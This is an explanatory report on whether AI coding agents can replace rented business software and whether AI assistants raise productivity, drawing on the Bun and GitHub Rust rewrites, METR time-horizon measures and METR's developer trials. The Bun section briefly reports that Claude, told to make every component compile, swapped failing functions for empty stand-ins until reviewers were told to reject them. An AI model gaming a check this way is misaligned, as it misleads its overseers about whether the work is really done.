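# Can AI coding agents replace commercial software, and do enterprise AI assistants raise productivity?

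## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence?

Software as a service (SaaS) is software that a vendor runs and updates, and that customers subscribe to and usually use through a web browser. The model spread after about 2000, and by 2023 it was the main way vendors delivered applications. Salesforce, which tracks a firm's customers and sales, is a typical product. Before the 1990s, businesses mostly ran bespoke software, which an organisation's own staff or a contractor wrote for that organisation alone. Bill Vass, chief technology officer of the consultancy Booz Allen, recalled that period in Tech Brew's *Is it really the end of SaaS as we know it?* (2026) and thought AI could push companies partway back to bespoke software.

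A software subscription covers hosting, bug fixes, security patches and support as well as the code. In regulated industries, the vendor also keeps the certificates and audit records that a regulator will ask for. The vendor spreads the cost of all this over many customers, which a company building software for itself cannot do. These services matter most for a system of record, the application that holds the authoritative version of a company's data, such as its payroll.

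Most vendors charge per seat, where a seat is one named user's right to use the product. Bain's *Per-Seat Software Pricing Isn't Dead, but New Models Are Gaining Steam* explains that this suited both sides because business software was worth paying for when it made each employee more productive, customers could forecast the bill from their headcount, and the vendor's revenue grew whenever a customer hired.

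Two claims about AI are relevant to that bill. One is that companies can now build much of this software themselves. The other is that AI assistants, which companies also mostly rent by the seat, raise the productivity of the people who use them. The claims are connected because building software gets cheaper relative to renting it if AI makes developers much more productive. Without that gain, the case for building is much weaker.

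### Coding assistants, coding agents and office assistants

A coding assistant suggests or edits code while a developer works. For example, when a developer types the first line of a function that adds sales tax to an order, GitHub Copilot can suggest the rest. A coding agent plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. A manager might ask Claude Code for a web page where staff can book meeting rooms. The agent then writes the files, runs tests and uses the error messages to fix faults until the tests pass. An office assistant works inside email, documents, meetings and chat. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for instance, can summarize a thread of forty emails in a paragraph and draft a reply.

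Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, distinguishes coding assistants, which respond to one prompt at a time within a developer's own workflow, from coding agents, which carry a whole task through planning, testing and repair. GitHub has sold both kinds under the Copilot name, which Microsoft also uses for its office product. A finding about "Copilot" therefore means little unless the reader knows which product was studied and what year it dates from. A trial of 2023 coding assistants is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

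Agents also made vibe coding possible for people who cannot program. These users describe the software they want and accept the code largely unread. In early February 2026, two CNBC reporters with no coding experience produced a working copy of a dashboard from Monday.com, a project-management product, in under an hour. Alexey Korotich of Wrike, a competitor of Monday.com, told Tech Brew that such dashboards had been easy to build for years, and that the hard parts were data governance, back-end infrastructure and reliability. Korotich sells software, so he has an interest in saying this, but the reporters tested only whether they could build a dashboard, not whether they could handle the parts he called hard.

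### Two ways in which AI could displace commercial software

A customer may build a replacement for commercial software and cancel the subscription, or keep the software and let AI agents operate it, so that fewer people need seats. Investors feared both when software shares fell in February 2026, and people often conflate them in public debate.

AI agents could hurt a software vendor by replacing its product or by reducing the number of people who use it. Suppose a company rents a customer-support application for 50 employees at $100 a month each. If agents take over half the work and the company gives up 25 seats, the vendor loses half its revenue from that customer, even though nobody has built a replacement for the application. A common defence of the industry is that agents will use existing software rather than end the need for it, a view that Kahn (2026), in *Wall Street is convinced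 AI will kill SaaS*, attributes to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. This answers the fear of replacement, but a vendor that charges per human user could still lose revenue.

Vendors can respond to falling seat numbers by changing what they charge for. The trade publication VKTR reported an October 2025 count of 30 SaaS vendors, in which around 65% had added a charge for AI usage or features on top of seats, about 35% had raised seat prices and bundled AI in, and none had moved to charging by results. Falling seat numbers are therefore partly a pricing problem, and a vendor could lose seats while customers still needed its product as much as before.

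Some cases fit neither description neatly. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) point out in *The Customer Is the Builder* that a general AI subscription may take over a narrow task, such as paraphrasing text, so that a company drops the specialised tool without building anything. A company might also use the possibility of building its own software to get a better price, as the economist Oliver Hart suggested to Kahn. AI would then have changed the market without causing a cancellation. The main concern here is companies replacing commercial software with software they build themselves.

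### The ladder of productivity claims

Productivity is output per hour of work, but people use the word for at least five different things, and a gain in one does not necessarily lead to a gain in the next. A hypothetical company shows why.

A company employs ten developers, who each work 40 hours and finish four pull requests a week (a pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the main program). Each pull request takes ten hours, with two and a half spent writing code and seven and a half spent on other work, such as finding out what the user needs and testing. The company then subscribes to a coding assistant that halves the time spent writing code.

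| Level of the claim | Result in the example | Why the gain shrinks or stops |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on a task | Writing the code takes 50% less time | Writing was only a quarter of the job |
| Output per worker | 4.6 pull requests a week instead of 4, or 14% more | This assumes that every freed hour goes into more work |
| Output of the firm | Developers submit 46 a week instead of 40, but reviewers can check only 42: a gain of 5% | Review has become the bottleneck |
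| Profit | The seats cost $6,000 a year and the extra features bring in $4,000: a loss of $2,000 | Customers pay for what they value, whatever the number of pull requests |
| National productivity | The $4,000 came from customers who left a domestic rival: no change | One firm's gain was another's loss |

So "AI halves coding time" and "AI lost the company money" can both be true of the same ten people. Profit might instead rise by far more than 5% if the two additional pull requests a week included the feature a large customer was waiting for.

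Evidence from real workplaces already raises doubts about whether saving time increases output. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. They asked how AI had changed the hours each task took and, separately, how much each worker now produced relative to a pre-AI output of 100. Among people who had used AI in the previous week, working time had fallen by an average of 3.8%. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, which is practically zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly used the saved time as leisure on the job. That is plausible, but workers estimated both their time saved and their change in output, and noise in those estimates would also push the correlation towards zero.

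Between the worker and the firm stands the bottleneck, a stage whose limited capacity holds back total output however fast the other stages become. In the example, review simply caps the gain. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show that matters can get worse than that: AI can cut the average human time per task and still make work wait longer. Their model is a queue in front of a team with limited attention. For a single reviewer, the average wait before a task gets attention is

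$$W=\frac{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[T^2]}{2\,(1-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[T])}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of tasks arriving per hour, $T$ is the human time a task consumes, including any later repair, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. The time enters as a square, so a few very long tasks count heavily.

Suppose 0.8 tasks arrive per hour and each takes exactly one hour by hand. The average wait is two hours. With AI, a person spends 18 minutes checking each draft, but one draft in ten hides an error that later takes five hours to repair. Average human time per task falls from 60 minutes to 48, but the average wait rises to 3.2 hours. If 0.95 tasks arrive per hour instead, the manual system is close to overload, and AI cuts the average wait from 9.5 hours to 5.7 because the saving in average time relieves the queue. This calculation shows that average time per task, the figure most studies report,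 is not enough to determine whether a team delivers sooner. It doesn't measure how often AI makes waits longer in real companies.

Output counts may also miss real benefits, because AI can lead to better work, less mental strain or a wider range of tasks rather than more units. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that adoption does not guarantee a productivity gain, accepts that measurement matters but replies that a badly prepared organisation will fail to capture the benefit however it is measured. Both points can be true. A flat count of pull requests doesn't prove that a tool is useless, but a claim that the tool improved quality still needs evidence.

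### How strong the different kinds of evidence are

A randomised trial uses chance to decide which people or tasks get the tool. The groups then differ only by the tool and by chance, and the chance differences shrink as the trial gets larger. This makes it the best design for showing that the tool caused a difference. However, the result applies to the people, work and version of the tool in the trial, and may not hold for others.

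Another complication in company trials is that many people ignore the tool they are given. Suppose a lottery gives ten employees an office assistant and ten of their colleagues nothing. Four of the ten use it and save five hours a week each, while the other six never open it. The effect on actual users is five hours a week. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being offered the tool, including on people who never used it. Here it is 20 hours divided by ten people, or two hours a week each, and this is the relevant number for a company deciding whether to pay for ten seats.

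Comparing the four users with the six others could mislead, because the four chose to use the tool. They may have had the most email, in which case the comparison would mix the tool's effect with that of the workload. The lottery prevents this problem only in the comparison between the two groups of ten. Uptake can also vary widely. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) summarises a large study of an office assistant in which average usage ranged from 6.3% at one firm to 75% at another. If the benefit per user were the same, the intention-to-treat effects at those two firms would differ almost twelvefold.

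When access to a tool wasn't assigned at random, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. If adopters go from 20 to 26 releases (packaged versions of a program made available to users) a quarter, while similar companies without the tool go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or two releases a quarter. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. A company that hired five engineers in the same month it bought the tool violates that assumption.

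Usage logs record what people did, such as how many emails they opened or how much code they submitted. They don't rely on people's memory, and they can cover millions of users. But they don't show whether the activity was useful, and without a comparison group they can't show what would have happened without AI. Spending records are more direct evidence of replacement because they show cancelled subscriptions, but they can miss growth in the software that firms build for themselves. US national accounts value this software by what firms pay their developers, as Malo and colleagues note. If the same developers build twice as much with agents, the recorded value stays the same.

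Self-reports measure speed less reliably than any of these. In the trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24% and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but the tools had slowed them down. This is a reason for caution about *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), in which about 95% of respondents perceived a gain. The study warns that respondents may have been optimistic or given the answers they thought were wanted. Satisfaction is also different from time saved. Of 2,898 engineers covered in *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants,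 found more positive results than neutral or negative ones, but concluded that the apparent strength of the effect depends partly on how studies measure it.

Surveys paid for by a vendor have these problems and a commercial interest as well, since the sponsor can choose the questions, the sample and what to publish. They can still include results that don't suit the sponsor. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites a vendor-commissioned survey of more than 200 technology leaders in which 92% were confident that AI-generated code was ready for live use, while 81% reported more production problems linked to it. For some questions there is little evidence besides surveys. For example, there is no invoice to show that a company decided against buying a product.

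Malo and colleagues distinguish between making a program, having a viable replacement for purchased software, and actually paying a vendor less. They describe five steps from the first to the last, each of which can fail: agents get better at software tasks, people build more software, more of it competes with commercial products, the alternatives attract users, and buyers change what they buy. A boom in new programs is evidence of the second step, but it doesn't show whether buyers have changed what they buy. A direct test would fix the task and the required standard before an agent starts, then compare the cost of buying with the total cost of model charges, staff time, checking, hosting and later repairs. Malo and colleagues have not run that test, and they found few studies that observe whether customers stop buying a product once they can build a substitute.

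## How much of a business application can a coding agent build today?

A coding agent can write most of the code for an ordinary business application. In 2026, agents also rewrote two much larger programs of roughly 800,000 lines each. But the engineers on those projects had a working program to copy and tests that would expose errors in the copy. A company that wants its own customer-records system first has to work out what the system should do, and some of what a vendor provides isn't code.

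Suppose a company with 30 salespeople sells and services commercial ovens. It rents a customer-records system, and a manager asks a coding agent to build a replacement that tracks customers, contacts, sales in progress and service visits.

### From the request to a running application

The agent starts by reading the request and any files the manager provides, such as an export of the current customer list. One customer is a restaurant chain with twelve branches, each of which orders its own ovens while head office pays. The request doesn't settle whether the chain counts as one customer or twelve, so the agent can ask, or it can pick an answer and carry on.

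Next, the agent writes a plan listing the database tables, the screens and the order of work. The manager can correct a wrong assumption most easily at this stage, because no code depends on it yet.

The code has three layers. The database holds tables of companies, contacts, sales and visits, linked so that each contact belongs to a company. The server applies the rules, for example by rejecting a sales record that has no customer. The interface is the forms and lists that staff see in their browsers. An agent can write all three layers and install the ready-made components they need.

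The agent then runs the application and tests it. One test might add a contact, reload the page and check that the phone number is still there. If the test fails, the agent corrects the code and tries again. It can repeat this loop for hours unattended, but it only corrects faults that a test detects. In a new project, the agent often writes the tests too, based on the same interpretation of the request. If it mistook the restaurant chain for twelve customers, its tests will check for twelve customers and pass despite the mistake.

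Finally, the agent writes the configuration that starts the database and server on a hosting company's machines. Someone at the oven company still has to open the hosting account, decide what access the agent gets, choose the day staff stop using the old system, and look after the new one from then on.

### Two very large rewrites

Bun is a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and his team kept having to fix crashes and leaks caused by memory-management mistakes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer and about 64 simultaneous copies of Claude moved all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

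Sumner has an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. He also had unusually good tools, since he used a model that was not yet available to the public. However, outsiders can check the central result because Bun's code and tests are public.

The job took much more than one request. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other copies of Claude. They tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. At least two other copies reviewed the code each copy wrote. The reviewers saw only the changes and were told to look for reasons they wouldn't work. The first full draft took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and none of it worked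 yet. Most of the remaining time went on fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then failing tests.

Sumner also had to step in when the process went wrong. About two minutes into the main run, the copies began interfering with each other's unsaved work, until Sumner banned the commands responsible. Later, Sumner asked for every component to compile, and Claude technically met the request by replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and the workarounds stopped within a few hours.

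Sumner merged the new code once the test suite passed on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. On Linux, the suite runs almost 1.4 million checks. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same work, and says the team would never have spent that time on it. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since mid-June.

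Even so, 19 known faults got past those checks, and the team has since fixed them. One was a temporary value left in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit that limit. The oven company's system could have the same kind of fault, working with 200 sample customers but failing with the full list.

GitHub moved more gradually when it rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, reports that the rewrite produced 800,000 lines of production Rust and argues that a project of this size wasn't affordable before agents. It took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Old and new code ran together during the migration, so GitHub could keep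 shipping releases. People reviewed the changes, but 800,000 lines across 128 pull requests averages more than 6,000 lines each, far more than a reviewer normally reads at once, so automated tests presumably did much of the checking.

*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines credited the GitHub rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for. That sum covers only the use of the models, not the time people spent reviewing the changes.

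For comparison, in 2021 the software company Sentry converted 95,000 lines from JavaScript to TypeScript, a closely related language. The work took around ten engineers a year and a half, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* estimates the cost at $2–4 million. That estimate is for salaries, which the AI bills for Bun and GitHub leave out, so comparing the figures directly would exaggerate the saving. The difference in time is still hard to explain without the agents.

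### What a new application lacks

In both rewrites, the old program's behaviour defined almost everything the new one should do. If a Rust function returned a different result from the same function in Zig, the Rust version was normally wrong, and nobody had to ask a user. Sumner points out that Bun also had the advantage of tests written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could define correct behaviour for both versions.

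The oven company has nothing like this. Perhaps nobody has written down who inherits a customer when a salesperson leaves, or whether a free repair under warranty should appear in the sales figures. Two managers may give different answers. Often the staff will discover what they want only after using a first version and disliking it.

A company leaving a vendor is somewhere between these two situations, because it has an existing product to copy. It can see how that product behaves, export its own data and write tests that compare the old system with the new one. It can also leave out any features its staff never use, which may be most of them. But it doesn't have the vendor's code, or the tests the vendor wrote after years of complaints from other customers.

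### Benchmarks for whole applications

Some newer benchmarks test whether an agent can build a complete application from a description. *FullStack-Agent* (2026) introduced one with 101 website requests in ordinary language. The benchmark has 647 tests of the interface, 604 of the server and 389 of the database, or about 16 tests per website. Earlier benchmarks of this kind mainly tested the interface, which is a serious gap because a page can look finished even if the server and database behind it don't work.

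For the interface tests, an AI judge operates the finished website as a user would. The researchers also collect the database's log of what each action stored. In the oven company's system, the log would reveal a form that displays "customer saved" but saves nothing. For the server tests, the judge first finds the addresses through which other programs can send requests to the server. The judge can make mistakes. AI also helped write the server and database tests, which people then refined.

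*VISTA* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build applications from a design handoff, the set of page designs that a designer passes to developers. The agents work without anyone approving their individual steps. For a web application, they must deliver the code and a configuration file for running it, and *VISTA* then evaluates the application in a browser. A second track covers Android apps, which run on a simulated phone with a real server and database behind them.

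*VISTA* gives the agent written requirements alone, requirements with pictures of the pages, or both of these with a machine-readable description of the page structure. It also varies whether the agent can choose its own programming tools. The main results come from the fullest input with a free choice of tools, which is a good test of turning a finished design into working software. The oven company's manager would be closer to the text-only version, though even that version starts with requirements someone has already written.

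### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers record or estimate how long a skilled person needs for each task and then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which it succeeds half the time. The standard calculation fits a curve of this form:

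$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, also measured in human time, and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the model has a 50% chance of success. If $h$ is 40 hours and $\beta$ is 0.86, its success rate is 80% on tasks that take a person about 8 hours. The model itself may finish much sooner.

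In METR's November 2026 update to these measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A good developer would perhaps need a week to build a modest first version of the oven company's system, if the requirements were clear.

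The update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has much to do with business software, but deciding what a sales team needs also takes judgement and can't be checked automatically.

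Training helps explain the difference. AI developers can have a model attempt millions of programming problems and reward the answers that pass a test. This is much harder to do for tasks whose answers can't be scored quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

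Measurement is getting harder partly because the tests are now too easy for the models. Most tasks behind METR's original figures took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model solves nearly all of them, its score can't distinguish a horizon of two days from one of two weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR had few of them, and it had often estimated how long they take people instead of measuring it.

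The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere between 17 and 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

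A more basic objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. Naam got the extrapolated figures by converting a general capability score into METR's units, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The internal data also concern research, which is probably messier than building a customer-records system. Still, the oven company would be unwise to assume that an agent with a one-week horizon can take over any week of its developers' work.

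How much a failure matters also depends on whether anyone notices it. A 50% success rate is quite useful with a test suite like Bun's, because the tests identify the failed attempts and the agent can try again. Without such tests, a person has to check every attempt.

### The parts of a customer-records system

The table below divides the oven company's system into parts. Most parts need some code and some knowledge of the firm, and several also need something from outside that no programmer could write.

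| Part | What an agent can build | What the firm has to decide | What code cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and contacts | Database, forms, search | Whether a chain with twelve branches is one customer | Nothing |
| Sales in progress | Stages, reminders, approval steps | When a sale counts as won, and who may approve a discount | Nothing |
| Reports | Charts, totals, forecasts | Which figures managers will act on | Comparison figures from other companies |
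| Old records | Import program, search for duplicates | Which of two conflicting records is right | Nothing |
| Access | Logins, permissions, a log of changes | Who may see whose customers | An independent auditor's certificate |
| Email and calendar | The code for the connection | Which messages belong in a customer's record | The email provider's permission to connect |
| Invoices and payments | Invoice pages, matching of payments to invoices | Credit terms for each customer | An agreement with a bank, and any registration that the tax authority requires |
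| Add-ons | A way for other programs to connect | Which connections staff need | Other companies that already make add-ons for the product |

The code in the second column is mostly routine. Agents successfully translated Bun's web server, package manager and parsers for several languages, all of which are harder to write than a contact form. Designing new software is different from translating existing code, but forms, searches and permissions follow patterns developers have used thousands of times.

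The work in the third column probably takes more of the staff's time. An agent can help by interviewing salespeople, listing the cases they disagree on and building two versions for them to try. But it can't settle a dispute between the sales director and the finance director over when a sale counts as won, because the answer determines who gets a bonus.

The last column matters more for some companies than for others. A vendor needs security certificates to reassure thousands of customers, whereas a company building for its own staff may need fewer. But if the oven company supplies hospitals, they may ask it for the same evidence they would ask of a vendor. The company can avoid some of these problems by keeping its rented accounting product, which already has the bank connection, and having the agent build only the customer records and a link between the two.

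That compromise isn't available when customers pay mainly for access to the other users. The oven company may also pay to advertise jobs on a recruitment site. An agent could copy the site's pages, but the copy would have no applicants.

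## Do coding assistants and agents make developers faster?

An agent that can finish a long task alone may still save its user little time. The developer has to explain the task, wait, read the result and fix any mistakes, and on some tasks this takes longer than writing the code by hand. Researchers have used randomised trials to measure the net effect since the early days of GitHub Copilot. By the time they publish, many developers have moved on to newer tools, so a trial's date matters almost as much as its result.

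### Early trials of autocomplete

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), by Sida Peng and three colleagues, describes a trial in which programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could, some of them with the early, autocomplete version of GitHub Copilot. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that the programmers with Copilot took 55.8% less time. METR's researchers later objected that a basic web server is unlike most software work, and that the model had probably seen many similar programs in its training data. The participants could also see the automatic tests that their server had to pass.

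Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues ran field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed about 26% more tasks, and the less experienced developers gained most. *Vibe Coding* describes this as roughly half the earlier effect, but it is comparing 26% more tasks with 55.8% less time per task. Taking 55.8% less time per task means completing 126% more tasks in an hour, so the gain in the field was closer to a fifth of the gain in the laboratory. This is roughly what one would expect, since developers at work spend much of the day on things other than writing code.

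The field experiments counted pull requests, but a developer can split the same work into more pull requests, and an assistant may encourage this by making small changes easy. METR designed its trial to avoid this problem.

### METR's trial in early 2025

METR recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

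Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, the developer could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined every task before the coin flip, splitting up the work or writing longer code couldn't make AI look more productive.

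The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported how long each one took, including changes that reviewers asked for. METR estimated the effect with a regression that in simplified form is

$$\ln T = a + b\,A + c\,\ln F$$

where $T$ is the time a task took, $A$ is 1 if the coin allowed AI and 0 if it didn't, and $F$ is the developer's own forecast of the time needed without AI. The percentage change in time due to AI is then $e^{b}-1$. The forecast matters because the coin had, by luck, allowed AI on slightly harder tasks. A plain comparison of averages made the AI tasks 34% longer. After the correction for difficulty they were 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

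Economists and machine-learning experts whom METR asked expected AI to cut the time by 39% and 38% respectively, which was further off than the developers' own forecast. After the trial, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20%. On a task that takes two hours without AI, that would mean finishing in 1 hour 36 minutes, but the measured average effect implies about 2 hours 23 minutes.

The developers' forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the times the tasks actually took, so they could tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged the effect of AI. The screen recordings show a possible reason. Developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort with AI, which may have made the time seem shorter, although METR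 found no clear evidence that the developers were trading speed for ease.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* found the same gap in the wider research, with a stronger positive pattern in studies of developers' perceptions than in studies with objective measurements.

### Why the developers were slower

METR examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. With only 16 developers, it couldn't test each explanation separately with much confidence, so the explanations are better treated as informed guesses.

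One of the five is the developers' optimism, which would have led them to use AI on tasks where it didn't help. Another is their familiarity with the code. They slowed down more on tasks they knew well, where an expert can often make the change faster than they can explain it. The projects were also large, old and complicated, and depended on knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why the team had rejected an apparently sensible design years earlier.

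The last of the five is unreliable output. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it, so better models would have helped more than faster ones.

These projects also set high standards for documentation, style and tests. In preliminary work, METR found that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change but did not meet some of these standards. The problem persisted into 2026. In March, according to its *Notes*, METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' changes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests.

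Developers in the trial who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount to those who hadn't, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This weakens the common objection that the developers didn't know how to use the tools, which is reasonable given that only 44% had used Cursor before. A developer with hundreds of hours of practice might still have done better. METR also found evidence against several other objections, including that the developers used outdated models or broke the rules.

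The extra time spent on tasks with AI did not clearly produce better work. Code quality was similar with and without AI. Developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour a task was forecast to take, which might mean they did more than the task required, but METR judged the evidence on this mixed.

METR warned against applying the result to other settings, and suggested that AI might considerably speed up small new projects or work in unfamiliar code. That seems likely, but AI doesn't always speed up unfamiliar work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers had to learn a new library, a package of ready-made code. AI produced no statistically significant gain in speed, and the engineers who had it scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. Those who delegated the work to AI tended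 to learn less than those who used it to understand the work, though the engineers chose how to use it.

The interval of 2% to 39% also understates how much results could differ elsewhere, because it accounts for chance within the trial but not for differences between these developers and others. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumed that the true effect varies between settings as much as it does in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, repeat trials could produce anything from 55% less time to 193% more, even with the same AI models, and the probability of a slowdown was between 66% and 79%. By this analysis, the trial was decent evidence that AI slowed down some experts, but weak evidence about developers as a whole.

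### The late-2025 follow-up

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second METR trial, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. By then many developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

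The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result by itself rules out that AI made no difference. Even so, the returning developers' result differs markedly from that of the first trial, whose interval ran from 2% to 39% more time and barely overlaps with the new one.

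*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, written under the pseudonym TFD (2026), pooled all 57 developers and found a 6% speed-up. It estimated that the developer who gained most was 25% faster.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, mainly because the trial lost the people and tasks for which AI was most useful. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks included in the trial.

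Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each, so using it throughout would reduce the total from 20 hours to 14, or by 30%. But the developer can guess which four tasks suit AI and leaves them out of the trial to avoid having to do them by hand. The trial randomly assigns the remaining six to be done with or without AI, and correctly finds that AI has no effect on them.

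Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks from its study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, a time saving of 90%.

Other developers refused to take part. Developers who find AI useful for nearly everything have little reason to join a trial that forbids it for half their work, so the trial lost some of the most enthusiastic users and all their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

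The study also lost data after tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks assigned without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was.

All this makes an underestimate likely but not certain. The developers withheld tasks on which they *expected* AI to help, and the first trial had shown how wrong such expectations can be. If AI would not have sped up the withheld tasks, leaving them out did not cause an underestimate.

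TFD's analysis gives some reason to think the expectations were partly right this time. On tasks where developers expected AI to save at least an hour, the measured speed-up was 12%, compared with 5% on the rest. However, TFD tried different cut-offs and chose one that gave a larger gap, and didn't calculate how uncertain the two figures were. TFD also made a deliberately generous adjustment, assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest gains. This gave a speed-up of about 20%. The true figure could be higher, since the missing tasks may have gained far more than any in the data. But METR points out that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

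### Measuring time when several agents run at once

Agents also make it hard to tell how long a task took. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes explaining task A to an agent, works on task B for the 50 minutes the agent needs, and then spends ten minutes checking the agent's work on A. Task A would have taken an hour by hand.

If the developer records the time from start to finish, A took 70 minutes and AI made it 17% slower. Recording only the time spent working on A gives 20 minutes, a saving of two thirds. The second figure is closer to the truth here, because the developer also got 50 minutes of work done on B. But switching between tasks can slow the developer down. If B took longer because the developer kept thinking about A, some of that extra time should count toward A, and an ordinary timesheet wouldn't show it.

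A developer running five agents at once may not be able to say how long each task took, and some developers in the late-2025 trial told METR they had this problem. Total output over a week would be a better measure, but developers could then change which tasks they take on, which would remove the advantage of fixing tasks in advance. Some participants had already begun to choose different kinds of work to suit the agents.

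Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the entire trial would make it harder for developers to withhold individual tasks. But METR expects that even more of the keenest AI users would then refuse to take part, and that the trial would need more developers to detect the same effect.

### Comparing one AI model with another

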